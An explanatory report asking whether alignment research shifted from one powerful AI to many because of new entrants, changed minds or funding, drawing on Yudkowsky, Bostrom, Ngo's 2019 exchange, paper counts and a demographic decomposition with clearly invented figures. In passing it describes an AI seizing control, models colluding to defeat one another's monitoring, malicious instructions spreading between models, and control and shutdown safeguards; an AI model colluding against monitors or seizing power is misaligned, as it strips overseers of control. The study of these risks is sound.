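# Did new people, rather than new evidence, turn alignment research from one powerful AI to many?

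## What is said to have changed, and what could explain it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, especially systems more capable than people. It took shape in the early 2000s around a few writers. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They usually pictured one AI system that surpasses all rivals. Much of the later work considers many powerful systems, with different owners, acting at the same time. In this report, the "single-system framing" means treating the danger, or the research problem, as the behaviour of one powerful system, and the "many-system framing" means treating it as the joint behaviour of several or many.

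One explanation for the change is that machine-learning academics, governance and social-science researchers, and new funders joined the field from about 2015 and brought the many-system framing with them. This would have moved the field's average view even if hardly anyone already in it changed their mind. Two rival explanations are that researchers found the arguments and evidence for many systems persuasive, and that funders rewarded work on many systems. The answer matters to outsiders because the change is some evidence about how AI will go if researchers weighed the old picture of one powerful AI and rejected it, but much weaker evidence if the field filled up with people who had never considered it.

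### Friendly AI and the singleton

Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines this as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) adds that the design must keep working after the AI has improved far past the human level, perhaps very quickly. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody can restrain such an AI by force.

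The expectation that this would happen "very quickly" came from an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. In the version Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, such machines would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. If one machine goes through this sudden jump in capability, called a discontinuity, before any other has started, it will have no equals by the time the others arrive, which is why the argument leads to a single system.

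Yudkowsky had a separate reason for thinking about one system, unrelated to speed. In a passage on what he called the Sysop Scenario, he discussed Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in a great many independent "polises", each with its own operating system. He doubted that an arrangement in which every advanced AI became the operating system of its own polis would last, since sooner or later one of the AIs would turn aggressor, which would be enough to start a war. He put no numbers on this, but if each AI independently had a one per cent chance of turning aggressor, a hundred of them would include at least one aggressor about 63 per cent of the time. The argument assumes that attack beats defence, and Yudkowsky admitted that either could have the advantage. But he thought perfect defences would be no better, because a ruling class inside one polis could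 then torture trillions of minds and nobody outside could stop it.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (written in 2005 and published in a journal in 2006) supplied the general concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine that no rival can threaten would count, as would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a world in which all advanced cultures had converged on the same values.

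A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom said it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world of ten thousand powerful AI systems under one enforceable treaty is a singleton, and a researcher who studies how those systems interact is still doing many-system work. So a forecast of a singleton is a forecast that there will be one authority at the top. It implies that there will be only one AI system only if that authority is itself an AI that allows no others.

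Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these ideas to a wide public, does combine the two counts. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The first one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everybody else, and could then form a singleton. He adds the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nobody can assume that the singleton will share human values. The singleton step makes the conclusion so bleak, because an AI with bad goals and no rivals would decide the future. If it had capable rivals, it would still be a grave problem, but somebody might be able to contain it. Even a lead of months may give the frontrunner enough time to deal with its competitors, according to the book's chapter on decisive strategic advantage.

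Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines these in its glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios* as scenarios in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The chapter is mostly about what happens to wages, wealth and population once anybody can copy a software worker. But it also describes how a multipolar world could still become a singleton. A second technological transition might be large enough to give one system the decisive advantage that nobody won in the first, or the world's powers might unite by treaty.

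The founders emphasized a single system, but that emphasis was disputed. In 2014 the researcher Katja Grace led an online reading group's discussion of decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence 7*. When the group reached the multipolar chapter in January 2015, she cautioned that Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably did not reflect any broader consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing loudly for the opposite view.

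### Three meanings of "how many"

When people say the field moved from one AI to many, they may mean that researchers now predict many powerful systems (the expected number), model many (the studied number), or want many to exist (the desired number).

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) addresses how many powerful AIs to expect. It points out defects in the existing arguments for domination by a single AI and argues that competition among many is a real possibility. This is a modest forecast, since someone can accept it and still think a single winner more likely.

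Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" is an example of studying one system. He worried that a self-improving AI might improve rapidly overnight while its programmers slept, so he proposed counting the improvements it makes to itself without supervision. At 50,000, the AI stops improving and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The problem involves only one AI and the people who built it. The safeguard would make as much sense if Yudkowsky expected fifty such AIs, though each team would have to install it.

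Most of Bostrom's essay is about the desired number. He argued that a good singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful scramble to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards outcomes nobody wants. But he also pointed out that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. In a world of many states, a ruinous one loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform, but none of this protects the subjects of a bad singleton. Bostrom kept these arguments separate from his forecast that Earth-originating life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

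The number of AIs a researcher expects can differ from the number they study or want. A researcher who expects many AIs may study one, reasoning that nobody can make many AIs safe without knowing how to make one safe. The post *AGIs as collectives* studies many systems (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can do). It compares one more intelligent AI with many copies that have learned to cooperate, and concludes that, for a given method of training, it is unclear which people should prefer. Wu, by contrast, argues that competition is possible and would be better for humanity than a single AI in power.

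Evidence about one of these numbers is therefore poor evidence about another. If the count of papers on multi-agent safety (research on risks from interactions between AI systems) doubles, the studied number has risen, even if no author has revised a forecast. A survey on the odds of one AI taking over the world provides evidence about the expected number, but little about what the respondents work on.

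### The 2019 exchange

People in the field have publicly discussed who changed its mind at least once, though not specifically about the number of AI systems. In January 2019, Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* reported that attendees at a conference gave very different reasons for thinking the subject important. Ngo separated six arguments. The oldest was that a superintelligent maximiser, an AI that pursues some fixed goal as hard as possible, would rapidly seize control. Ngo called this the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field. The second was that it is difficult to give an AI the goal one intends. Another, from the researcher Paul Christiano, was that fairly ordinary AI systems would become the world's dominant economic actors, and competition would put any firm or country that slowed down to align its own systems at a disadvantage.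 The other three concerned the unreliability of human values under extreme power, deliberate misuse and accidents, and the size of AI's likely effects.

The maximiser argument centres on one AI, while Christiano's involves a whole economy of them. Discussing Christiano's argument, Ngo noted that aligning many agents with many humans is much harder than aligning one with one, because differences in values can bring agents into conflict even when each is faithful to its own people. So both framings were in circulation by then, as separate reasons for the same worry.

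Ngo wrote that when conclusions stay the same while the reasons for them change, this is a warning sign of motivated cognition, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. He called the variety of arguments weak evidence against their quality.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions from the early days, replied that he thought the charge unfair to the founders. He said many of the supposedly new arguments had been there early on, though perhaps nobody had written them up clearly or stressed them as much as the danger of maximisers. His examples were the Sysop Scenario and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which updated Yudkowsky's account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. It proposed aiming at, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and Wei Dai thought this already took human unreliability seriously.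 He also wrote that people had focused on creating a singleton partly because they, himself included, feared that competition among many powers might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes, and not only because they believed in a sudden local explosion of intelligence.

This is a participant's memory, many years on, and it defends his own side, but the old texts support it. Yudkowsky was worrying in 2001 about the one aggressor among many AIs, and Bostrom's 2005 case for a good singleton was almost entirely a case against uncoordinated competition. At least some incumbents (people already in the field before about 2015) had thought about a world of many systems and wanted one system because of the dangers they saw in that world. Losing confidence that anybody would, or should, build that one system could have been enough to turn them towards many-system research later, without any discovery that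 many systems were possible.

Ngo apologised, and he reworded the charge so that it fell on "a field" whose reasons change and no longer on any individual. He also set out which shifts he had in mind. Researchers had grown more concerned about giving an AI the intended goal; they talked less of self-improvement and more of scaling up hardware, and more of them expected a gradual takeoff; they took Christiano's argument more seriously; and they had criticised the old grounds for believing that an advanced AI would be a maximiser at all. Speaking, as he said, as a newcomer with a limited view of the history, he offered these possible reasons:

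- (A) None of the original proponents changed their minds, but new people came in because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and formed new perspectives.
- (B) Some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly.
- (C) Readers had misinterpreted the original proponents, or the proponents had overstressed some of their beliefs, and the shifts were only changes in emphasis.

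Ngo had no strong view about the relative weight of these, but said he would be rather surprised if any one of them were mainly responsible for all the shifts. He and Wei Dai disagreed about what A and B would imply. Ngo thought they were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he became slightly less confident in the original arguments when he found more shifts than he had supposed. Wei Dai answered that some newcomers will dissent and some founders will recant in any field, however important, and that he saw no more of either here than he would expect. Another commenter, Vaniver, mostly favoured C, arguing that successes with narrow AI had made it plausible that people could build a dangerous system directly, piece by piece, so nobody needed to assume that the system would develop mostly by improving itself.

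Vaniver's comment exposes a gap in the list. A, B and C sort a change by whose views moved. They leave open what moved them, and the same piece of evidence could work through any of the three. (Ngo himself went on to supply a case of B, if a "newcomer" can count: he later added a note to the post saying that his views had shifted significantly, and that he now saw several of the six arguments as facets of one.)

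Applying the list to the number of systems causes further problems. Ngo was explaining why the reasons for a fixed conclusion had changed, and none of his four shifts is about how many AIs there will be, although gradual takeoff and Christiano's argument are closely related. He said that no single explanation would do for all four shifts together, but one explanation could still account for nearly all of a particular shift. His newcomers are also people who were drawn in by the founders' arguments and then disagreed. An economist or machine-learning professor who brought a many-agent picture from their own discipline, and perhaps never read the founders, doesn't fit A as he wrote it. The meaning of "emphasis" also becomes less clear, because a change of emphasis matters little for the expected number but is nearly all that the studied number measures. Money is also missing from the list.

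### Three hypotheses

The composition hypothesis widens Ngo's A. The hypothesis is that entrants, people who joined after about 2015, already favoured the many-system framing when they arrived, or took it from their home disciplines, while incumbents largely kept their views. The field's average view would then have moved through a composition effect, the part of a change in a group's average that comes from changes in who belongs to the group. If this is right, entrants should differ from incumbents on arrival, and incumbents asked twice, years apart, should give much the same answer.

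The argument-and-evidence hypothesis is that people changed their views because they encountered good reasons to. The main sign would be within-person change, meaning that existing members changed their minds, and this should follow some identifiable argument or event. But arguments can also persuade people before they join the field. If a student joins after being convinced by the case for gradual progress, any survey will show this as a composition effect, even though the cause was an argument.

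The funding hypothesis is that researchers took up many-system problems because grants and jobs were available for that work. If so, the number of AI systems they study should change with the funding, while the number they forecast might hardly change. New funders also matter to the composition hypothesis, because they are newcomers to the field with their own expectations. These two roles can be distinguished when a funder pays for work on many systems but the recipients still expect one.

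All three explanations can be partly true, even of one person's career. Suppose an argument against sudden jumps in capability persuades a grant-maker to set up a fellowship on interactions between AI systems, and a game theorist who has spent her career modelling many players wins it. The fellowship changes her choice of topic, and her arrival shifts the field's average focus. To apportion the credit, we would need to know what she would have worked on without the fellowship, and whether the grant-maker would have funded it without the argument.

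## How much did the assumed number of systems change?

Whether new people or new evidence caused the change matters only if the change was large. Forecasts have changed in at least one respect: some researchers now argue in print that there will be many powerful systems, whereas the best-known founders argued that there would be one. Research topics have changed much less. In the two and a half years to July 2024, the three leading AI companies published 80 papers on making AI systems safe, and by one careful count, none was mainly about how AI systems interact.

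### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at papers from January 2022 to July 2024 to find out which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were leaving to others. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding work the companies would do anyway.

They first read existing research agendas and taxonomies, including ARCHES, a 2020 agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and consulted experts to arrive at 11 categories of technical work that could make AI systems less likely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. Then they went through the three companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read each paper's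 title and abstract, put the paper in the one category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgements) | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (good behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% |
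| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous capabilities) | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (deliberately misaligned models, built for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% |

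The zero for multi-agent safety understates what the companies were doing, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that each paper was assigned to only one category. In debate, for instance, two copies of an AI argue and a human judges who is right, but the method is classified as "enhancing human feedback" because its purpose is to help people judge a model's answers. Several other safety methods use one model to watch or attack another, and all of them could fail if the models colluded. A paper on such a method may well discuss collusion and still be counted in another category.

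The search also missed relevant papers. Google DeepMind had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team, which did not describe its work in terms of safety, and the company had helped to develop Melting Pot, which tests for tendencies such as cooperation among several agents. The search excluded papers like these from the 80 for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title without any of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues cite four relevant ones dated 2022 or 2023. Adding all four would raise multi-agent safety's share from zero to just under 5 per cent (4 of 84). The true share could be higher, since these are only examples, but multi-agent safety would need a great many more papers to rival human feedback or interpretability.

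Companies also don't publish all their research. Safety research can make a product more capable, which is a reason to keep it from competitors. Delaney and colleagues saw signs that company leaders cared more about multi-agent safety than the publication record suggests: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind both sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports relevant research.

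To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. A company has a reputation to protect if its AI system does something harmful, because everybody can see who made it. When the harm comes from several companies' systems interacting, it is hard to know whom to blame or to write a regulation that makes any one company responsible. Companies might also run into antitrust law if they tested their systems together. But customers will want AI agents that can deal safely with other agents, so the research should become more useful as companies release more systems that act on their own. Overall, Delaney and colleagues did not expect the incentives to shift strongly. They named multi-agent safety as one of three areas that might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academia.

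These incentives could produce a count near zero no matter how many powerful systems the companies' researchers expected. The 80 papers come from three openly competing firms, so nobody working at one of them can believe that its AI is the only capable one in the world, though they may believe it will pull ahead. A safety researcher who expects dozens of powerful systems can still retrain only her own employer's model. So the count is good evidence that researchers at these companies were still studying single systems in 2024, but very little evidence about how many systems they expected.

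### What many-system researchers say about the rest of the field

People who work on many systems have the same impression of where the effort goes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that most work on AI safety focuses on issues such as the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. The Cooperative AI Foundation published their report, which has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and non-profits. The report continues a line of work that began with the 2020 agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

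Most of the report classifies what can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), as when two self-driving cars each misjudge what the other will do. Agents with different goals may fail to cooperate when cooperating would have been better (conflict). Agents may also cooperate where people do not want them to (collusion), for example by keeping prices high in a market that depends on competition.

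Hammond and colleagues then describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information. A small change to a few agents may alter the behaviour of a whole network. Training and commercial competition may select for undesirable traits. Systems that adapt to one another may fall into feedback loops. Agents may be unable to make promises that others can trust. A group may have goals or abilities that none of its members has. Attackers gain new methods, such as coordinating a swarm of agents or compromising one agent to reach the rest.

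If this is right, making each system safe will not be enough. Faithful agents can still conflict with each other, as Ngo noted, and an error that is tolerable in one agent may compound as others build on it.

Hammond and colleagues give two reasons why these risks have had so little attention. The first is that groups of advanced agents were still rare in 2025, and many of those that existed worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. The second is that researchers have not yet solved the simpler problem of making one advanced system safe. Neither reason involves a belief that only one powerful system will exist.

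Hammond and colleagues support their claim about "most work" by citing three earlier surveys of open problems, but they give no count. One of the surveys, by Anwar and colleagues in 2024, has several pages on multi-agent risks, and Delaney and colleagues cite those pages when they define their multi-agent category. The topic was therefore already on some lists of open problems, but few of the papers in the company count addressed it.

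### AGI as a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, make a stronger claim about the same imbalance in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They write that safety research has concentrated on individual systems, and that this focus rests on an assumption that AGI will eventually arrive as a single, "monolithic" system. Their examples of such research include training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it to follow a written set of principles, and monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

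The first part of the claim agrees with the count of company papers. It is not fully independent of Hammond and colleagues' judgement, since Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier co-wrote both papers. People who introduce a neglected topic also have some reason to emphasise the neglect. The second part of the claim is doubtful. A method for training one model would make just as much sense in a world of many, as would Yudkowsky's controlled ascent. Tomašev and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the usual methods leave out what happens between systems, but this does not show what the developers of those methods expected.

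They themselves forecast that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. They illustrate this with four agents producing a financial report. The first takes the request and assembles the results, the second searches for market news and company filings, the third extracts the revenue and income figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. If the network gained enough such skills across enough areas, it would amount to a general intelligence, possibly without anybody noticing, because there would be no single new model for a company to test.

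They expect this mainly because of cost. A frontier model is an expensive way to do most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This increases demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Common communication standards make the agents easier to combine.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that safety work should go beyond aligning individual agents and govern the network they form. They propose markets for AI agents inside a controlled environment, partly cut off from the open internet and the real financial system. These markets would have rules, monitoring and human checks on what gets out. They call the patchwork scenario "highly plausible" and say it should be considered seriously. The scenario is compatible with Bostrom's forecast of an eventual singleton, since a patchwork of agents could still operate under one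 authority.

The patchwork idea also makes it less clear what counts as one system. Tomašev and colleagues compare some groups of agents to corporations, which can act as coherent entities with aims that differ from those of their members. A network like that contains many systems, but it might behave like one to the people trying to control it. Copies of a model are similarly hard to count. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. Those instances count as one system in research on how to train the model, but as millions in research on what they do to each other.

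Delaney and colleagues listed no multi-agent papers from three companies, including Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* appeared 17 months after the period they covered ended. It has "safety" in its title and a first author at Google DeepMind, so a repeat of their count would almost certainly include it, and the total would no longer be zero. A handful of such papers would still be a small share of the companies' output.

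### Counts for the wider field

Academics and non-profits might be doing more many-system work than the companies. Delaney and colleagues describe multi-agent safety as a nascent approach that academia and civil society had explored. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an informal 2022 overview that covers this wider group, lists research groups by the problem they were trying to solve. It lists Encultured as working on "multipolar failure from lack of coordination" through a video game. Encultured had about three people and had only announced itself that August. The overview estimates that the alignment teams at one large organisation had 20 to 25 full-time staff.

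The most recent count comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series from Arb Research. The review sorts papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025 into research agendas and lists some outputs under each. There are 772 outputs, not counting the separate lists for each company. The six agendas under the heading "Multi-agent first" have 62 of them, or 8 per cent.

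That 8 per cent overstates the amount of many-system work, because much of the group is about many people rather than many AIs. One of its agendas covers the variety of human values and cultures. Another would derive an AI's values from an idealised form of civic deliberation. A third treats institutions, cultures and even the competing drives inside one AI as things to align. The two agendas explicitly about aligning multiple AIs, one on theory and one on tools, have 12 outputs each, for a total of 24 out of 772, or about 3 per cent. Sparse coding, a single technique for interpreting a model's internals, has 44.

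Both percentages are rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and one piece of work can appear under several agendas. A commenter complained that three of the titles the review listed for their organisation seemed to have been invented by a language model, although the links were correct.

The 3 per cent is hard to compare with a figure from an earlier year because the reviewers changed their method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) searched conferences and a preprint server for work that does not show up on the field's usual forums, which the previous year's review had not done in the same way. Academic game theorists are probably more likely to publish at a conference than on LessWrong, so a wider search would tend to find more multi-agent papers even if nobody had written any more of them. Counting only the work under multi-agent headings would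 also miss relevant papers. The 2024 review lists a paper on secret collusion between AI systems, and another on malicious instructions that spread from one language model to the next, in a section on attacking current models.

A topic's small share of research in one year is also a poor guide to its share the next. Control, like multi-agent safety, had no papers in the count of company research, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly called its approach control. The 2025 review lists 22 outputs on control, almost as many as on aligning multiple AIs. The two counts cover different groups of researchers, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a new research topic can become established within about a year.

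None of these counts begins before 2022. They can show that many-system work was a small part of the field in the mid-2020s, but they cannot show how much smaller it was before about 2015, when the entrants began to arrive. If it is only about 3 per cent of listed outputs now, though, it cannot have grown by more than about three percentage points on the same measure. Any story in which the field as a whole went over to studying many systems is therefore wrong, at least for technical research. (The yearly reviews leave out policy and strategy, where the change may have been larger.)

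### Six agendas by expected, studied and desired number

To find out what researchers expect or want, somebody has to read their arguments, and the table below does this for six agendas.

The latest entry is *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents. It discusses the patchwork hypothesis and argues for methods that would detect and govern AGI whether it arrives as one system or as many. It says that even a single AGI would have to operate among weaker agents, institutions and people. The entry for Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a 2019 model in which many limited services together provide advanced capabilities, follows the description by Tomašev and colleagues, which covers his forecast but not his preferences.

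| Agenda | Expected number | Studied number | Desired number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Friendly AI (2001) | One | One | One, by implication |
| Bostrom's essay on singletons and *Superintelligence* (2005–2014) | One authority, more likely than not | Mostly one, with a chapter on many | One authority, if it is a good one |
| Drexler's AI services (2019) | Many | Many | Not stated |
| Safety papers from three companies (2022–2024), from Delaney and colleagues | Not stated | One | Not stated |
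| Tomašev and colleagues (2025) | Possibly many at first | Many | Leaning towards many |
| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) | One or many | Many | Not stated |

In these six cases, the expected number of systems moves partway from one to many. The two most recent agendas still allow for a single AGI, but also call for preparing for other possibilities. The number of systems studied follows the dates less closely, since the company papers come after Drexler and are still about one system. The founders had a view about how many powerful systems there ought to be (last column), while later researchers mostly leave the question alone. Researchers can take a world of many systems as given and study how to make it safe without saying whether one system would have been better.

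Another reader might fill in some cells differently. Tomašev and colleagues write that a decentralised economy of agents would serve real needs far more efficiently than any centralised model could. This looks like a preference for many systems, but the claim is about efficiency and the paper is about risk, so "not stated" would also be a defensible entry.

The choice of rows matters even more. If Wu's paper on competition between AIs and the report by Hammond and colleagues replaced the two founders, most of the table would be many-system agendas. If sparse coding and human feedback replaced Drexler and the 2026 paper, it would look as if researchers had hardly stopped studying one system at a time. One row also stands for 80 papers, while some others stand for a single document. So the table can show that the three numbers can differ and that agendas with each combination exist, but not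 how common any combination is. A 2021 survey that asked researchers about risk scenarios comes closer to showing how common each answer is for the expected number.

Each row also has different authors, so the table can't show whether any of the founders changed their minds.

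## How can new members be told apart from changed minds?

Demographers have a method that can separate the effect of new members from the effect of changed minds. A country's death rate can rise because people of every age have become more likely to die, or only because the population has grown older. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two such rates into those two parts, and social scientists later did the same with public opinion. For alignment research, the rate would be the share of researchers who expect many powerful AI systems, and the groups would be existing researchers and newcomers instead of age groups.

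### The calculation

A field's average view is each group's share of the field multiplied by that group's view, summed over the groups. The change in the average between two dates has two parts, each also summed over the groups:

- composition: the group's change in share × its average view over the two dates
- change of view: the group's average share over the two dates × its change in view

The effect of a change in a group's share and the effect of a change in its view always add up exactly to the total change in share times view. If the share goes from s₁ to s₂ and the view from v₁ to v₂, then s₂v₂ − s₁v₁ = (s₂ − s₁) × (v₁ + v₂)/2 + (s₁ + s₂)/2 × (v₂ − v₁). Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a version for averages that change continuously in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*.

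In an invented example, incumbents make up 80 per cent of the field in 2016, and 20 per cent of them expect many systems. Recent entrants make up the other 20 per cent, and 60 per cent of them expect many. By 2025, incumbents make up 20 per cent of the field and recent entrants 80 per cent, and both groups are somewhat more likely to expect many than they were in 2016.

| Invented figures | Share of field, 2016 → 2025 | Expect many, 2016 → 2025 | Composition | Change of view |
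|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 80% → 20% | 20% → 35% | −16.5 points | +7.5 points |
| Entrants | 20% → 80% | 60% → 70% | +39 points | +5 points |
| Whole field | 100% → 100% | 28% → 63% | +22.5 points | +12.5 points |

The incumbents' share falls by 60 points and their average view over the two dates is 27.5 per cent, which contributes −16.5 points. The entrants' share rises by 60 points and their average view is 65 per cent, which contributes +39 points. So 22.5 points of the 35-point rise are a composition effect, and the other 12.5 appear to be within-person change.

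With only two groups, multiplying the change in share (60 points) by the average gap between the groups' views (37.5 points) is a shortcut that also gives 22.5 points. A composition effect therefore needs both a gap and a change in shares. Many newcomers could join a field without changing its average view if they agreed with the incumbents. In a similar example from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, race may explain much of which people are poor, while a change in the population's racial make-up explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. So if a survey found that machine-learning professors expect more AI systems than the founders did, the composition hypothesis would still need evidence that enough of those professors joined.

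Some researchers prefer to split the change into three parts. They calculate the effect of the change in shares with views held at their old levels (24 points in the example) and the effect of the change in views with shares held at their old levels (14 points), and report the remainder as an interaction. The interaction in the example is −3 points because the incumbents, whose views changed more, were also the group that shrank. The tutorial *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* applies this method to Americans' declining support for laws against interracial marriage and finds a negligible interaction. The two-part formula divides the interaction equally between the other two parts, so the choice of formula matters little unless the interaction is large.

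The calculation also has to be done separately for each of the three numbers. For the studied number, there may be little to split, because many-system work is still such a small part of technical research.

### What it has found about public opinion

Sociologists call it cohort replacement when average opinion changes because older people die and younger people with different opinions take their place. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, separated this from individual change in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both contributed substantially, but the contribution of cohort replacement was steady, while that of individual change was erratic from one survey to the next. Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh (1994), in *Surging Environmentalism*, used 8,311 survey responses to study the growth of environmental concern in the 1980s. Cohort replacement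 contributed to the growth, but a shift across all cohorts at once was even more important.

The balance may also change over time, so one figure for a long period can mislead. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) studied American attitudes to same-sex relationships in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, and made separate estimates for three periods between 1973 and 2018. For alignment research, it would make sense to have separate estimates for at least the years before and after capable language models became common.

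These studies compare groups of people, whereas a panel survey puts the same questions to the same people repeatedly. It can therefore show whether individuals change their minds, though a passing mood can look like a change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) contrasts two models. In the "active updating" model, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it for anything new, so a change lasts until something new prompts another. In the "settled dispositions" model, a person has a fixed tendency, formed earlier in life, and current events shift their answers only temporarily. Two answers from each person aren't enough to tell the models apart, because a move from "one system" to "many systems" fits both. A third answer helps, since a person with a settled disposition will tend to drift back.

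Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the 2006 to 2014 panels of a large American survey. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better, and most of the apparent change was short-lived or measurement error. In *How common is opinion change*, Vaisey (2023) used up to 17 rounds of questions and counted a change as real only if someone crossed the midpoint of a scale and did not cross back. He concluded that most contemporary cultural change comes from cohort replacement, with possible exceptions for very prominent issues such as gay rights.

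I think this would be only a slight reason to expect composition effects among voters, and it is a weaker one for alignment researchers, who are paid to think about the future of AI and hear objections to their views all the time.

The evidence on voters is disputed. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports that long-running panels show lasting change after major life transitions. Joining a new research field might well be such a transition.

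### The same figures with nobody changing their mind

In the invented example, the 12.5 points of "change of view" may not include anyone who changed their mind. Suppose the field had 100 people in 2016, 80 of them incumbents, and nobody left. If those 80 were 20 per cent of the field in 2025, the field had grown to 400 people, and 300 of the 320 entrants had arrived after the first survey. If the original 20 entrants kept their views and about 71 per cent of the later arrivals expected many systems, the entrants' figure would still rise from 60 to 70 per cent. The 5 points in the entrants' row would then also be due to composition, which would account for 27.5 of the 35 points.

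Departures can also raise the share of incumbents who expect many systems, even if nobody changes their mind. In 2016, 16 of the 80 incumbents expected many systems, or 20 per cent. If 34 of the other 64 left the field and no other incumbent did, the share would rise to 16 of 46, or 35 per cent. Later arrivals and departures together could therefore produce the whole rise.

The method can also miss people who changed their minds. If ten incumbents came to expect many systems while ten others stopped expecting them, the group's figure would stay at 20 per cent, even though a quarter of its members had changed their minds.

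Finer groups reduce these errors. For instance, splitting entrants by year of arrival would expose the problem with the 5 points. If each person is a group of one, the change-of-view part includes only people who gave a different answer the second time. This is why a panel, which asks the same people twice, is much more useful than two separate surveys.

### Entrants who came because of an argument

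Even a perfect panel would not show why new members hold their views. People persuaded by an argument before they joined the field still add to the composition effect, so that effect could account for 100 per cent of the field's change in view even if good arguments caused the whole change.

An argument can also draw people into the field without changing their forecasts. An economist who has always modelled competing firms may read an essay on AI risk, realise that her models apply to it, and join. Her many-system framing came from her discipline, as the composition hypothesis predicts, but she would not have entered the field without the essay's argument.

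One way to separate these cases is to compare entrants with colleagues from the same discipline who never joined. If 70 per cent of the economists who enter alignment research expect many systems, and 70 per cent of other economists do too, the entrants probably brought the view with them. If only 40 per cent of other economists expect many, then either the field attracted an unusual set of economists or the entrants changed their minds as they joined. To tell which, somebody would need to know what the entrants used to think, preferably from answers they gave at the time, since people's memories of their old opinions are unreliable.

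### A moving boundary

The field's definition may change as well as its membership. One commenter on Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) suggested that the group's boundaries had moved. The commenter wrote that there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that the difference might be that they were now "inside the fence more than before".

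The effect could be large. In the invented field, 28 of the 100 people in 2016 expect many systems. Suppose another 100 academics work on interactions between software agents, 80 of them expect many systems, and nobody thinks of them as alignment researchers. If a later survey includes them, the share who expect many systems rises from 28 to 54 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind, job or research topic.

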